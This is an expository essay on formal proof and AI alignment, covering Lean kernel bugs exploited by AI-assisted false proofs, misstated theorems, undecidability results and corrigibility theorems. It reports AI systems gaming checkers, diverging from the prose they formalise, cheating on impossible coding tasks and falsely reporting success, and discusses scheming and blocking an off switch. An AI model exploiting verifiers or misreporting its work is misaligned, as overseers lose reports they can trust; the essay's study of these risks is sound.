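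On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which an AI had helped to write. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The supposed disproof contained no `sorry` and used no extra axioms. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

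The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) uses the same bug to prove that 0 = 1.

Leo de Moura explains the cause in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. In Lean, one type can contain another, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles this nesting by creating a helper type. If the container had a parameter that none of its fields used, the helper type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked the expression supplied for it. A malformed expression there was enough to prove anything. Lean's normal front end catches such expressions, so exploiting the bug required a metaprogram, which runs while Lean processes a file and can send definitions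 directly to the kernel.

Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report, and the kernel now checks the missing arguments. According to Lean's release notes, the bug could be exploited even against comparator. Nanoda didn't have this bug, but Kumar's proof also exploited an unrelated nanoda bug, which nanoda's developers had fixed only about a week earlier. Using two kernels still helps, because a false proof must exploit a different bug in each. But an attacker who knows both bugs can exploit them in one file.

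Neither Lean's notes nor Brossard's advisory names any genuine published result that depended on the bug. Ordinary proofs don't contain the kind of metaprogram needed to trigger it. Anyone who doubts an old proof can recheck it with the corrected kernel, as Brossard recommends for security-critical work.

People found several other kernel bugs in 2026, often with AI. In January, *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026) made Lean treat a negative number as a natural number. Lean then accepted proofs that this number is neither greater than 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 nor less than or equal to it. Hanson used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. In July, Patrick Hulin found another bug with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Lean's developers report that comparator was safe from it.

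In September the developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. One involved a 32-bit counter that tracks how many places use an object in memory. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, a crafted file could push the counter past its maximum and corrupt the object. A proof that exploited another of the bugs also passed nanoda. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had similar bugs.

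All three of the September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so Lean's developers consider them a danger only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. Those people include anyone who uses proof search, because a search is rewarded equally for exploiting the kernel and for proving the theorem. De Moura expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding these bugs. Researchers should therefore treat a proof from a search as if an attacker had written it, and check it with up-to-date versions of at least two kernels. Reviewers of the Riemann hypothesis proof also used several checkers.

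### Proofs of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still accept this version of Goldbach's conjecture:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : 2 < n) (h₂ : n % 2 = 0) (h₃ : n < 4) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The real conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The assumptions `h₁` and `h₂` limit *n* to those numbers. But `h₃` also requires *n* to be less than 4, and no even number lies between 2 and 4. The theorem is true only because no number satisfies its assumptions, and its proof just shows that they contradict each other.

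A reader can find this mistake by trying *n* = 4, but in a long file, the extra assumption could be hundreds of lines above the theorem. Rute (2025) warned on a forum for Lean users that an AI could make a bad proof look convincing just by putting inconsistent variables before the theorem, though such tricks had been rare.

A mistake that makes a statement too strong is less dangerous than one that makes it easier to prove. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Nobody can prove it, and failed attempts would probably expose the mistake. When a mistake makes a statement easier to prove, as in the Goldbach example, the proof succeeds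 and nobody gets a warning.

Meta made many translation mistakes in a project to put 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. In spring 2026 it announced a library of 45,000 verified declarations. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes the reactions of Lean users. One examined a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and could not find an accurate one. Another found that in algebraic geometry, the AI had proved only results already in mathlib.

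A statement that depends on long definitions can be hard to check, even for a careful reader. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true. If one definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, so the formal statement would be false and could not be proved. But the statement could still be provable if a definition were too broad.

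### Proofs that differ from the written argument

Bastounis and colleagues examine a different gap, between a formal proof and the prose it accompanies. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. ChatGPT's Lean version used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. Someone who saw only that the Lean code compiled might conclude that the written proof was correct.

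They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the written paper concerns a function recovered by undoing a differentiation. The paper bounds the size of the recovered function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of the original function, but the closest Lean lemma uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker. The Lean version of another result, a bound on the effect of pressure, has a different formula and reaches it by a different method.

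The Lean theorem is still valid, and the solutions do blow up. Bastounis and colleagues dispute only whether the Lean proof is evidence that the written proof is correct, and they don't claim to have found an error in the written proof. Nesterov (2026) points out in *Can AI truly prove anything?* that mathematicians have never written out every formal step, so some difference between the two proofs is normal. But anyone who reused the *m* + 4 bound in later work would be relying on a result that the cited Lean code doesn't prove.

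An AI's Lean proof can differ from the written argument it is meant to formalize because the AI keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel has no access to the prose. If the written argument is wrong, the AI can get a proof accepted only by finding a different argument. Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't remove the problem, since someone must then check the translation.

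The gap matters most when researchers study a proof to learn why a safety method works or to adapt one of the proof's steps to another system.

### How hard faithful translation is

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. Suppose a textbook contains a polynomial equation involving a natural number *n* and some unknowns. The author takes the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*n* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but *r* exists only if there is such an *n*.

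The equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so there is no smallest *n* for which it has no solution. A faithful translator should therefore refuse to translate the remark. But Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty, so a careless translation would give *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean would accept the theorem.

To know when to refuse, the translator must work out whether *n* exists. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem showed that no program can always tell whether a polynomial equation has a solution in natural numbers. Even a device that could answer that question for any single value of *n* would not be enough, because the translator might have to try 0, 1, 2 and so on forever. Bastounis and colleagues extend the argument to ever harder questions, for which more powerful devices would also fail. This is the basis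 for their informal claim that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem.

The claim applies to a translator that must decide correctly for every possible text, which people can't do either. A cautious translator could require a proof that *n* exists and refuse the text if it can't find one. It would reject some valid texts but never make this mistake. The theorem therefore doesn't show that ordinary papers are impossible to translate, and Meta's project is better evidence of the practical difficulty. AI can also help find the errors. Once the researchers told GPT-6 Astra which Navier–Stokes results to examine, it took about three minutes to describe each mismatch.

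### Tests for AI-written Lean

Buzzard's first test is to find the main theorem in the Lean code and compare it, including any definitions it uses, with the one in the paper. The next test is whether the code compiles. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory. Buzzard refused to make any claim about the proof until it compiled, which took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 GB of memory. AI-written code should also be compiled in a sandbox, because it could delete files or do other damage while it compiles.

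Comparator automates much of the rest. The user puts the trusted statement in a short challenge file, and the AI supplies a solution file with the same theorem and a full proof. Besides replaying the proof, comparator builds each file in a sandbox, checks that every definition used in the theorem's statement is the same in both, and rejects axioms that aren't on an approved list. Users can add nanoda as a second kernel. Compiling the solution before running comparator is unsafe, because the solution could alter the challenge file.

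Comparator would reject the version with `h₃` if the challenge file contained the real Goldbach conjecture, but would accept it if the challenge file itself contained `h₃`. Lean's *Comparator* documentation warns of another problem. Suppose a solver must answer whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and prove that the answer is equivalent to the hypothesis. The solver could give "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Someone therefore has to inspect any answer that the solver is free to define.

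Another safeguard is for a second person to restate the theorem independently, as a reader did for Lorell's result on natural latents. Two people are unlikely to make the same slip, but they may share a misconception.

OpenAI announced the release of 722 mathematics papers on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors (Chen, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, 2026). The next day it withdrew three papers (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). None of the three had Lean code. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it.

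The Lean code did not always cover a paper's main result either. Buzzard notes in the Xena post that of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. By mid-November nobody had systematically run Buzzard's tests on many of the other papers, although he had no reason to think those papers would fail.

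### Why wrong statements are worse in alignment

Number theorists seldom need to worry about whether mathlib defines "prime" correctly. Experts have checked the definition and used it in many theorems. An error in it would probably make some well-known result unprovable or an absurd one provable. Anyone can also test it on small cases, since everybody agrees that 7 is prime and 9 isn't.

Nobody has a definition of an honest AI system with that kind of record. Suppose a researcher defines an honest model as one that asserts only what it believes. The researcher can't observe beliefs directly, so a belief becomes any claim that the model confirms when someone asks about it:

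```lean
def Asserts (model : String → Bool) (claim : String) : Prop :=
  model claim = true

def Believes (model : String → Bool) (claim : String) : Prop :=
  model claim = true

theorem honest (model : String → Bool) (claim : String) :
    Asserts model claim → Believes model claim := by
  intro h
  exact h
```

Here a model is a function that answers true or false to any claim. Each definition might seem reasonable on its own, but together they make dishonesty impossible. The theorem holds for every model, including one that gives the wrong answer to every claim. The researcher could instead define beliefs with a probe on the model's activations, but the theorem would then depend on whether the probe measures beliefs correctly.

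A natural definition of corrigibility is that the system shuts down whenever someone presses the off button. A system that stops everyone from reaching the button meets this definition, because nobody ever presses the button. A rule against blocking the button requires a definition of blocking, which might not cover persuading people not to press it.

Researchers can catch the worst definitions by requiring two more proofs, that at least one clearly dishonest system fails the definition and that at least one useful system meets it. The definition of honesty above fails the first requirement because every model meets it. The equivalent test for the Goldbach example is to find one number that satisfies all the assumptions. But a definition can pass such tests and still misclassify a new kind of system.

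A proof that an AI system is honest is weaker evidence for the definitions it uses than the proof of the classification of finite simple groups was. Mathematicians had strong independent reasons to believe the classification theorem, but researchers have no comparable reason to believe that a new AI system is honest. A proof of its honesty may therefore only mean that the definition of honesty is too easy to satisfy. This is more likely if the search can choose the definitions as well as the proof, because it can then succeed by choosing easier ones. People should settle the definitions before the search begins and re-examine them if the proof is surprisingly easy.

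## Theorems about what cannot be decided or specified

Even if researchers agreed on a precise definition of an aligned program, they couldn't write a test that gives the right answer for every program. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem builds on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a second program could run the first on the second's own code and then do the opposite of what the first predicts, making the prediction wrong.

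Suppose a program called `aligned` could read the code of any program and correctly answer whether that program is aligned. Take any program *P* and build a new program *T*, which first runs *P* without showing its output and then, if *P* stops, behaves like some misaligned program. If *P* never stops, *T* runs forever without output. Suppose this counts as aligned. Then *T* is aligned exactly when *P* runs forever, so running `aligned` on *T* would determine whether *P* stops. Doing this for every *P* would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If running forever without output counts as misaligned, the same argument works when *T* behaves like an aligned program after *P* stops.

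The proof uses only the facts that alignment depends on what a program does and that some programs are aligned and others aren't. It therefore applies to any definition of alignment in terms of behaviour. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) had already applied the halting problem to the question of whether an AI system will harm people.

But a developer needs only one useful program with a proof, not a test that works for every program. Rice's theorem also doesn't cover rules about a program's text. For example, a checker can easily confirm that only one function in a program contains the command to send a payment. If that function is the spending guard described earlier, the spending limit holds whatever the rest of the program does.

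Some writers draw stronger conclusions than the theorem supports. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* applies the halting argument to language models and concludes that even preventing them from advocating violence is impossible, though it adds that this is no reason to give up. The argument shows only that nobody can always tell whether a given model would advocate violence. A developer could prevent it by making the system choose every reply from a list of approved sentences, though the system would be much less useful. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently powerful AI will be unpredictable. But a system that is unpredictable in most respects can still have a provable property, such as staying within a budget.

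### What finite evidence can settle

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that decides which AI-written programs may run. Every decision must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. What such certificates can establish depends on the rule:

| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can certificates cover every compliant program? |
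|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

Running a program until it performs a forbidden action proves that it can perform one. Waiting for a program to answer a request doesn't prove that it never will, because the answer might still come after any finite wait. The same problem arises when checking whether a program's output reveals a secret. If the program publishes a word when the secret is 0 and has published nothing so far when the secret is 1, it may still publish the same word in the second case.

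A rulebook that never approves an unsafe program can't provide certificates for every safe one. For any such rulebook, one can write a program that searches for a certificate approving itself and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. If such a certificate existed, the rulebook would have approved an unsafe program. So no certificate exists, the search never ends, and the program is safe. The program must contain a copy of the rulebook, so a rulebook of *n* bits misses a safe program of about *n* bits. Adding a rule for this program produces a longer rulebook, which misses another safe program.

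A time limit makes all three rules decidable, since the gatekeeper can run each program until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take nearly that long on some programs.

These exceptions seem to matter little in practice. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones. A gatekeeper can also refuse a safe program that lacks a certificate and ask the AI to write another program that does the same job. This policy is reasonable for short programs but would exclude almost any large neural network.

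### Machines that halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should build alignment into a system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. They would start with components proven to be aligned and combine them only in ways that preserve alignment.

Melo and colleagues' main example uses a judge, a function that takes an input and an output and decides whether the output is acceptable. If the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a fixed output that the judge is known to accept. Every output therefore passes, as long as the model halts so that the judge has an output to assess. A single pass through a neural network always halts, but an agent calls the network in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps,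 or giving the agent a time penalty that eventually outweighs any reward.

The judge and the step limit both work on trained models, because neither depends on what happens inside the network. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that evaluates one output at a time could also approve every step of a harmful plan.

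The other proposals help much less with trained systems. A time penalty makes an agent stop only if the agent maximises the reward minus the penalty, and training doesn't guarantee that. Melo and colleagues began with this problem, that a model may pursue something other than the objective its developers specified. Proving that a network's components are safe doesn't help either. The components are mostly additions and multiplications, and the same ones can make an honest model or a deceptive one, depending on the weights.

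Knowing that a program always halts makes its alignment decidable only if its inputs also have a fixed size, so that a computer could in principle try them all. For example, a program could take a number *n*, run another program *P* for *n* steps, and give a harmful answer if *P* has stopped by then. The first program halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever gives a harmful answer means solving the halting problem for *P*.

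Even when the input size is fixed, there are too many possible inputs to try them all. A prompt of 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2⁸⁰⁰ possible values, or about 7 × 10²⁴⁰. Checking every input for a single pass through a network is therefore decidable but takes too much computation. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, states that certifying alignment on every input is NP-hard for feedforward networks and undecidable for systems that can run any program.

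Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites similar results for narrower properties. Verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For one idealised kind of transformer it is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Großmann uses these results as part of the argument that alignment is not solvable in general, but notes that they concern the worst case and don't make every restricted system hard to verify. For example, α,β-CROWN reached an answer on most of its image-classifier tasks even though the general verification problem is NP-complete. The same caution applies to the results on the hardness of finding circuits.

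### Finding a proof and checking it

Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. If someone multiplies two secret 300-digit primes, a computer can check the factors with one multiplication, but no known method lets an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time. Similarly, a proof of 100 symbols takes almost no time to check, but with 50 symbols to choose from there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of that length. AlphaProof and language models avoid trying most of these strings by learning which steps tend to work. They can still miss a short proof that looks unlike anything in their training, so a failed search is weak evidence that no short proof exists.

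In a formal system strong enough for arithmetic, any limit on proof length that a program can calculate from a statement will be too short for some provable statements. Otherwise, a computer could decide whether any statement is provable by checking every proof up to the limit. This would solve the halting problem, because whenever a program halts, the system can prove that it does.

Other true statements have no proof at all in a given system. Suppose the system proves only true statements and could prove "*P* never stops" whenever that is true. A computer could then solve the halting problem by running *P* while searching for the proof, because either *P* would stop or the search would find the proof.

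A safety claim about a very short program can be as hard to settle as an open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle describes a program that goes through the even numbers and performs a forbidden action if it finds one above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to prove since 1742.

Programmers can avoid much of this difficulty by designing a program and its proof together, as when they supply the invariant for a loop. But nobody designs the weights of a trained network so that a short safety proof exists. The Alignment Research Center's riskier bet is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. If so, the lack of such design matters less than it seems. General theorems can't settle whether the bet is right, because they are consistent with both easy and hard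 cases.

### The cost of reaching agreement

A proof of alignment also needs a statement of what people want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree on one.

The model has *N* agents, some human and some AI, and *M* objectives, such as honesty and privacy. Each objective gives every state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents have different private information and, unlike in Aumann's theorem, may start with different beliefs. They exchange messages and update their beliefs by the rules of probability. They agree when, for every objective and every pair of agents, their expected scores differ by at most *ε* with probability greater than 1 − *δ*. If *ε* is 0.02, a person who expects a privacy score of 0.80 agrees on privacy with an AI that expects 0.79.

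Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, every method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

*M* · *N*² · log(1/*ε*)

Doubling the number of objectives therefore doubles the number of bits needed, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. The *N*² arises because the proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), adds up the bits that each pair of agents must exchange. If the AI systems had to agree only with one person and not with each other, there would be *N* − 1 pairs.

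Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable and that developers should choose a small set. The formula gives only limited support for this. With a million objectives, 100 agents and *ε* = 1/1,024, it gives 10⁶ × 10⁴ × 10 = 10¹¹ bits, or 12.5 gigabytes, ignoring the constant factor. Nobody could answer that many yes-or-no questions, but a language model's training text holds far more data, and much of it concerns what people want.

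The demands do become impossible to meet if every state of the world needs its own objective. A world with 100 yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible states. But people apply the same idea of honesty to many situations, so their values probably have much more structure than a separate objective for each state. The theorem proves that some objectives and starting beliefs are this demanding, but it doesn't prove that human values are among them.

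Further results depend on *D*, the number of states. For one class of methods, in which each bit can change beliefs only gradually, the bound rises to *M* · *N*² · (*D* · *ν* + log(1/*ε*)), where *ν* measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. If agents with limited computing power learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, they also need roughly a million samples to notice a disagreement that concerns only a one-in-a-million event. Nayebi therefore considers reward hacking inevitable somewhere in a large state space, and recommends concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. This is good advice for anyone who relies on tests, but the sampling bound wouldn't apply to a successful mechanistic estimate, which uses a network's structure to predict rare events.

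Later work suggests that full agreement may be the wrong target. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents who talk until they agree on the best action. In some games this can take arbitrarily many bits, even though a short conversation would be enough to choose a good action. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives another minimum amount of communication, which grows with the gap in capacity between the AI and the human. The paper doesn't calculate this minimum for any actual person and language model.

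### A theorem about corrigible agents

Nayebi proposes corrigibility as a small set of values that people could agree on. Its five standard conditions are that an agent shuts down when asked, doesn't stop people from pressing the off button, doesn't cause them to press it, creates only agents that are also corrigible, and otherwise does its job. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* shows that no single reward function of the usual kind can meet all five. The paper's way around this is to give the agent five separate rewards, weighted so that safety always outweighs the task.

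| Reward | What earns the highest reward | Example weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval before acting | 10 |
| Switch access | Keeping the off switch working | 7 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | 6 |
| Caution | Avoiding irreversible changes | 5 |
| Task | Doing the job well | 1 |

Suppose the task reward lies between −1 and 1. An agent that acts without approval gets −1 for deference instead of +1, so it loses 2 × 10 = 20 points. It could gain at most 12 points from truthfulness, 5 from caution and 2 from the task, or 19 in total. It can't gain from switch access, because acting without approval disables the switch in this model. Waiting is therefore always better. Similar calculations show that the agent also tells the truth and avoids irreversible changes.

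The theorem shows that an agent in a one-round game will be corrigible if it maximises the weighted sum. The agent defers because the developers reward deference directly, and the theorem's contribution is to show how large the weights must be. The developers must also be able to measure truthfulness and irreversibility, and training must produce an agent that pursues these rewards. Corrigibility alone doesn't guarantee that the agent does more good than harm. For that, the theorem assumes that the human switches the agent off whenever acting looks worse than stopping, and that stopping is not harmful on average.

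A second theorem covers several rounds, agents that create other agents, and rewards that a network has learned imperfectly. It limits the chance that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. But its conditions are very restrictive. Let *γ* be the value to the agent now of a reward of 1 in the next round, and let *W* be the sum of the five weights, with the task's weight multiplied by the largest possible task reward. The theorem requires three safety margins, each larger than

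*m* = 2*W* · *γ*/(1 − *γ*)

These margins force the weights for caution, truthfulness and switch access above *m*, and the weight for deference above 2*m*. *W* must then be more than 5*m*, which is possible only if *γ* is below 1/11. Such an agent gives very little weight to the next round, and even less to the later stages of a project that takes weeks.

The upper bound on the probability of failure also contains the factor 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term for each round. When *γ* is below 1/11, this factor exceeds 2.5 billion after ten rounds, so even tiny errors in the learned rewards make the bound useless.

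The guarantee also covers only agents that keep these rewards. If an attacker can change an agent arbitrarily, Rice's theorem applies again, so no program can always tell whether the altered agent will ever misbehave. The paper instead proposes checking sampled behaviour over a limited number of steps, which can still miss rare failures.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead modifies an existing goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. The method works for any goal and meets four of the five conditions, and an extension addresses any agents that the agent creates. The method only specifies the modified goal, so developers would still have to train a system that has it.

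## Researchers' accounts of how much of alignment can be formalized

Nobody has measured how much of alignment can be turned into problems with a precise statement and a trusted checker. There is no complete list of problems to count, and a problem can become precise once someone finds a good definition. Debate, for example, began in 2018 as a proposal for training AI systems, and five years later it had a theorem that Lean could check. The evidence therefore consists of researchers' arguments and their experience so far.

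### Short answers that experts would recognise

The most hopeful view, the Simple Alignment Solution Assumption, holds that many alignment problems, such as corrigibility or learning what people value, have simple solutions. One model for such a solution is expected utility, the rule that an agent should choose the action with the best outcome on average. The rule can be written in one line, and a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions must act as though they follow it.

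A solution to corrigibility would likewise be a mathematical structure, short when written in the right terms, with theorems showing that nothing very different meets the same conditions. Finding it might take years, but experts would need only a few days to recognise it. An AI system could therefore produce candidates without a full statement of the problem, and people would review the best ones.

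The search still needs a score. One suggestion is to look for simple structures with many short, useful theorems, counting a theorem as useful if it often helps to prove or disprove random mathematical statements. The false theorem 1 = 2 would score extremely well, because a contradiction proves anything, but requiring a checked proof of every theorem would exclude it. A more serious problem is that usefulness in mathematics has no particular connection with corrigibility. People would have to add their own conditions and see which gave interesting results. They would also have to keep some results away from anyone likely to run them, since a short, efficient design for a dangerous AI could score well.

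Work on corrigibility gives the assumption some support. Nayebi's five weighted rewards are short enough for an expert to understand in a few days. But the rewards depend on measures of truthfulness and irreversibility that nobody has written down, and the theorem for several rounds applies only to agents that care very little about the future. Learning people's values is a harder case because, although a short rule may exist, experts would have to judge whether it learns the right thing, and they can't do that by checking a proof. The assumption therefore relies on experts to recognise a good answer, and other researchers doubt that they reliably can.

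### Theory as a filter

A second hopeful view depends on formalizing much less of alignment. In 2026 researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn, founded a nonprofit called Resolution. They want it to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. The funder Coefficient Giving has awarded Resolution $160 million, of which $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the work needs.

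Resolution's founders believe that AI systems can now run experiments and do serious mathematics, but that people will struggle to tell real progress from apparent progress. They think theory would give people a second way to reject bad ideas. Resolution says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 work. If 90% of the good methods and 10% of the bad ones pass an experiment, 9 good and 99 bad methods remain. If attempting a proof is an equally accurate test, and its errors are independent of the experiment's, about 8 good and 10 bad methods pass both. Nearly half of the remaining methods work, compared with one in twelve after the experiment alone. But if the proof and the experiment rest on the same false assumption, the proof may rule out few of the 99 bad methods.

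Some of the proofs would be asymptotic guarantees, which show that the chance of unsafe behaviour becomes tolerably low with enough training and data. Researchers have proved such guarantees for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't aim to prove them for neural networks either. It plans to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, then use experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible. In debate, for instance, a theorem might show that both sides are honest once neither can gain by changing its strategy. The theorem doesn't help if training never reaches that point, and finding out whether it does requires a theory of learning. This is one reason the founders want the two fields in the same organisation.

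Such guarantees usually allow a small error rate. At a rate of one in a thousand, a system that makes a million decisions would fail about 1,000 times. Standard learning theory treats these failures as random, but the alignment team at UK AISI warns that an advanced system might control when they happen. A single mistake timed by the system could be a disaster, even if a thousand random ones could all be minor. The team expects these guarantees to be combined with other evidence to argue that a system is safe.

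Resolution's founders say their theories and proofs will concern toy models, so experiments could always add to the confidence a formal proof gives. They suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and think AI systems are still worse than the best human researchers at judging which theorems are worth proving. Like Christiano's bets at the Alignment Research Center, every line of research at Resolution could fail, and the founders aren't confident that automation will work in time.

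The remark about definitions matters most for proof search, which can help only after someone has written the definitions, and that may be the hardest part. The plan could still succeed if only a little of alignment can be formalized, as long as the formal part rules out bad ideas that experiments would not.

### Errors that nobody notices

Two of Resolution's founders, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, co-wrote the most detailed argument for doubt with Bowkis and one other person. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems helps to assess the next. Agent 1 and a team of people study Agent 2 and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers deploy Agent 2, which helps to assess Agent 3. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could lead people to deploy a dangerous system even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

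The argument is that human judgement is systematically flawed on some fuzzy tasks, which may include deciding how far an experiment on a small model applies to a large one. An AI system that learns from human judgement will learn the same mistakes, and human reviewers will miss them because their own judgement is flawed in the same way. The final estimate can then look convincing but be badly wrong.

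Human research has this problem too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse when AI systems do the work. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers catch. AI systems will also make some errors unlike those reviewers are used to looking for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce far more work than people have time to review carefully, and the work may eventually depend on concepts that no human understands.

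Research done by AI is also more likely to repeat one mistake many times, because copies of the same model share their weights and training data. Ten reassuring papers that rely on the same mistaken theory of AI behaviour provide little more evidence than one. Analysts made a similar mistake before 2008, when they priced mortgage investments using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. When prices fell, many investments that had looked independent failed together.

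Comparing the papers two at a time may not reveal that their errors are related. Suppose either exactly one of three findings is wrong or all three are, and the four possible cases are equally likely. Each finding is then wrong half the time, and knowing whether one is wrong doesn't help predict whether another is, so any two pass a test for independence. Yet all three are wrong a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if all three were independent.

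Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that AI systems already produce misleading work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The testers caught this behavior, so the results show that the models would mislead people, but not that people would fail to notice. The prediction that errors will become harder to catch depends more on the argument than on these results.

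In most sciences, later work corrects such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. That mistake did little harm, but a mistaken assessment of a very capable AI system might not be discovered until it causes harm.

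One reader replied that weak evidence is a greater danger than overconfidence. People know that AI-written research contains mistakes, so they will trust it less, and millions of AI-written papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human-written ones would. Undetected errors would then mainly slow progress. This prediction is reasonable for careful researchers, but they would still have to guess how much to discount the work, and a company that wants to release its next model has a motive to discount it too little.

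### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Charlie Griffin, who works with Bowkis, looks more closely at why alignment can't rely on trial and error. Griffin describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill them, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but much less informative.

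For an AI system built to make money, the trade-off between direct feedback and risk is fairly mild. Developers can train it on the value of a simulated trading account, then a real account, and finally a whole company. Each step gives more direct feedback and carries more risk, but even the last could go wrong several times without a catastrophe. Research on making AI more capable has similar feedback, because a good idea eventually improves a benchmark score. Griffin claims only that collecting this feedback is safe, not that more capable systems are.

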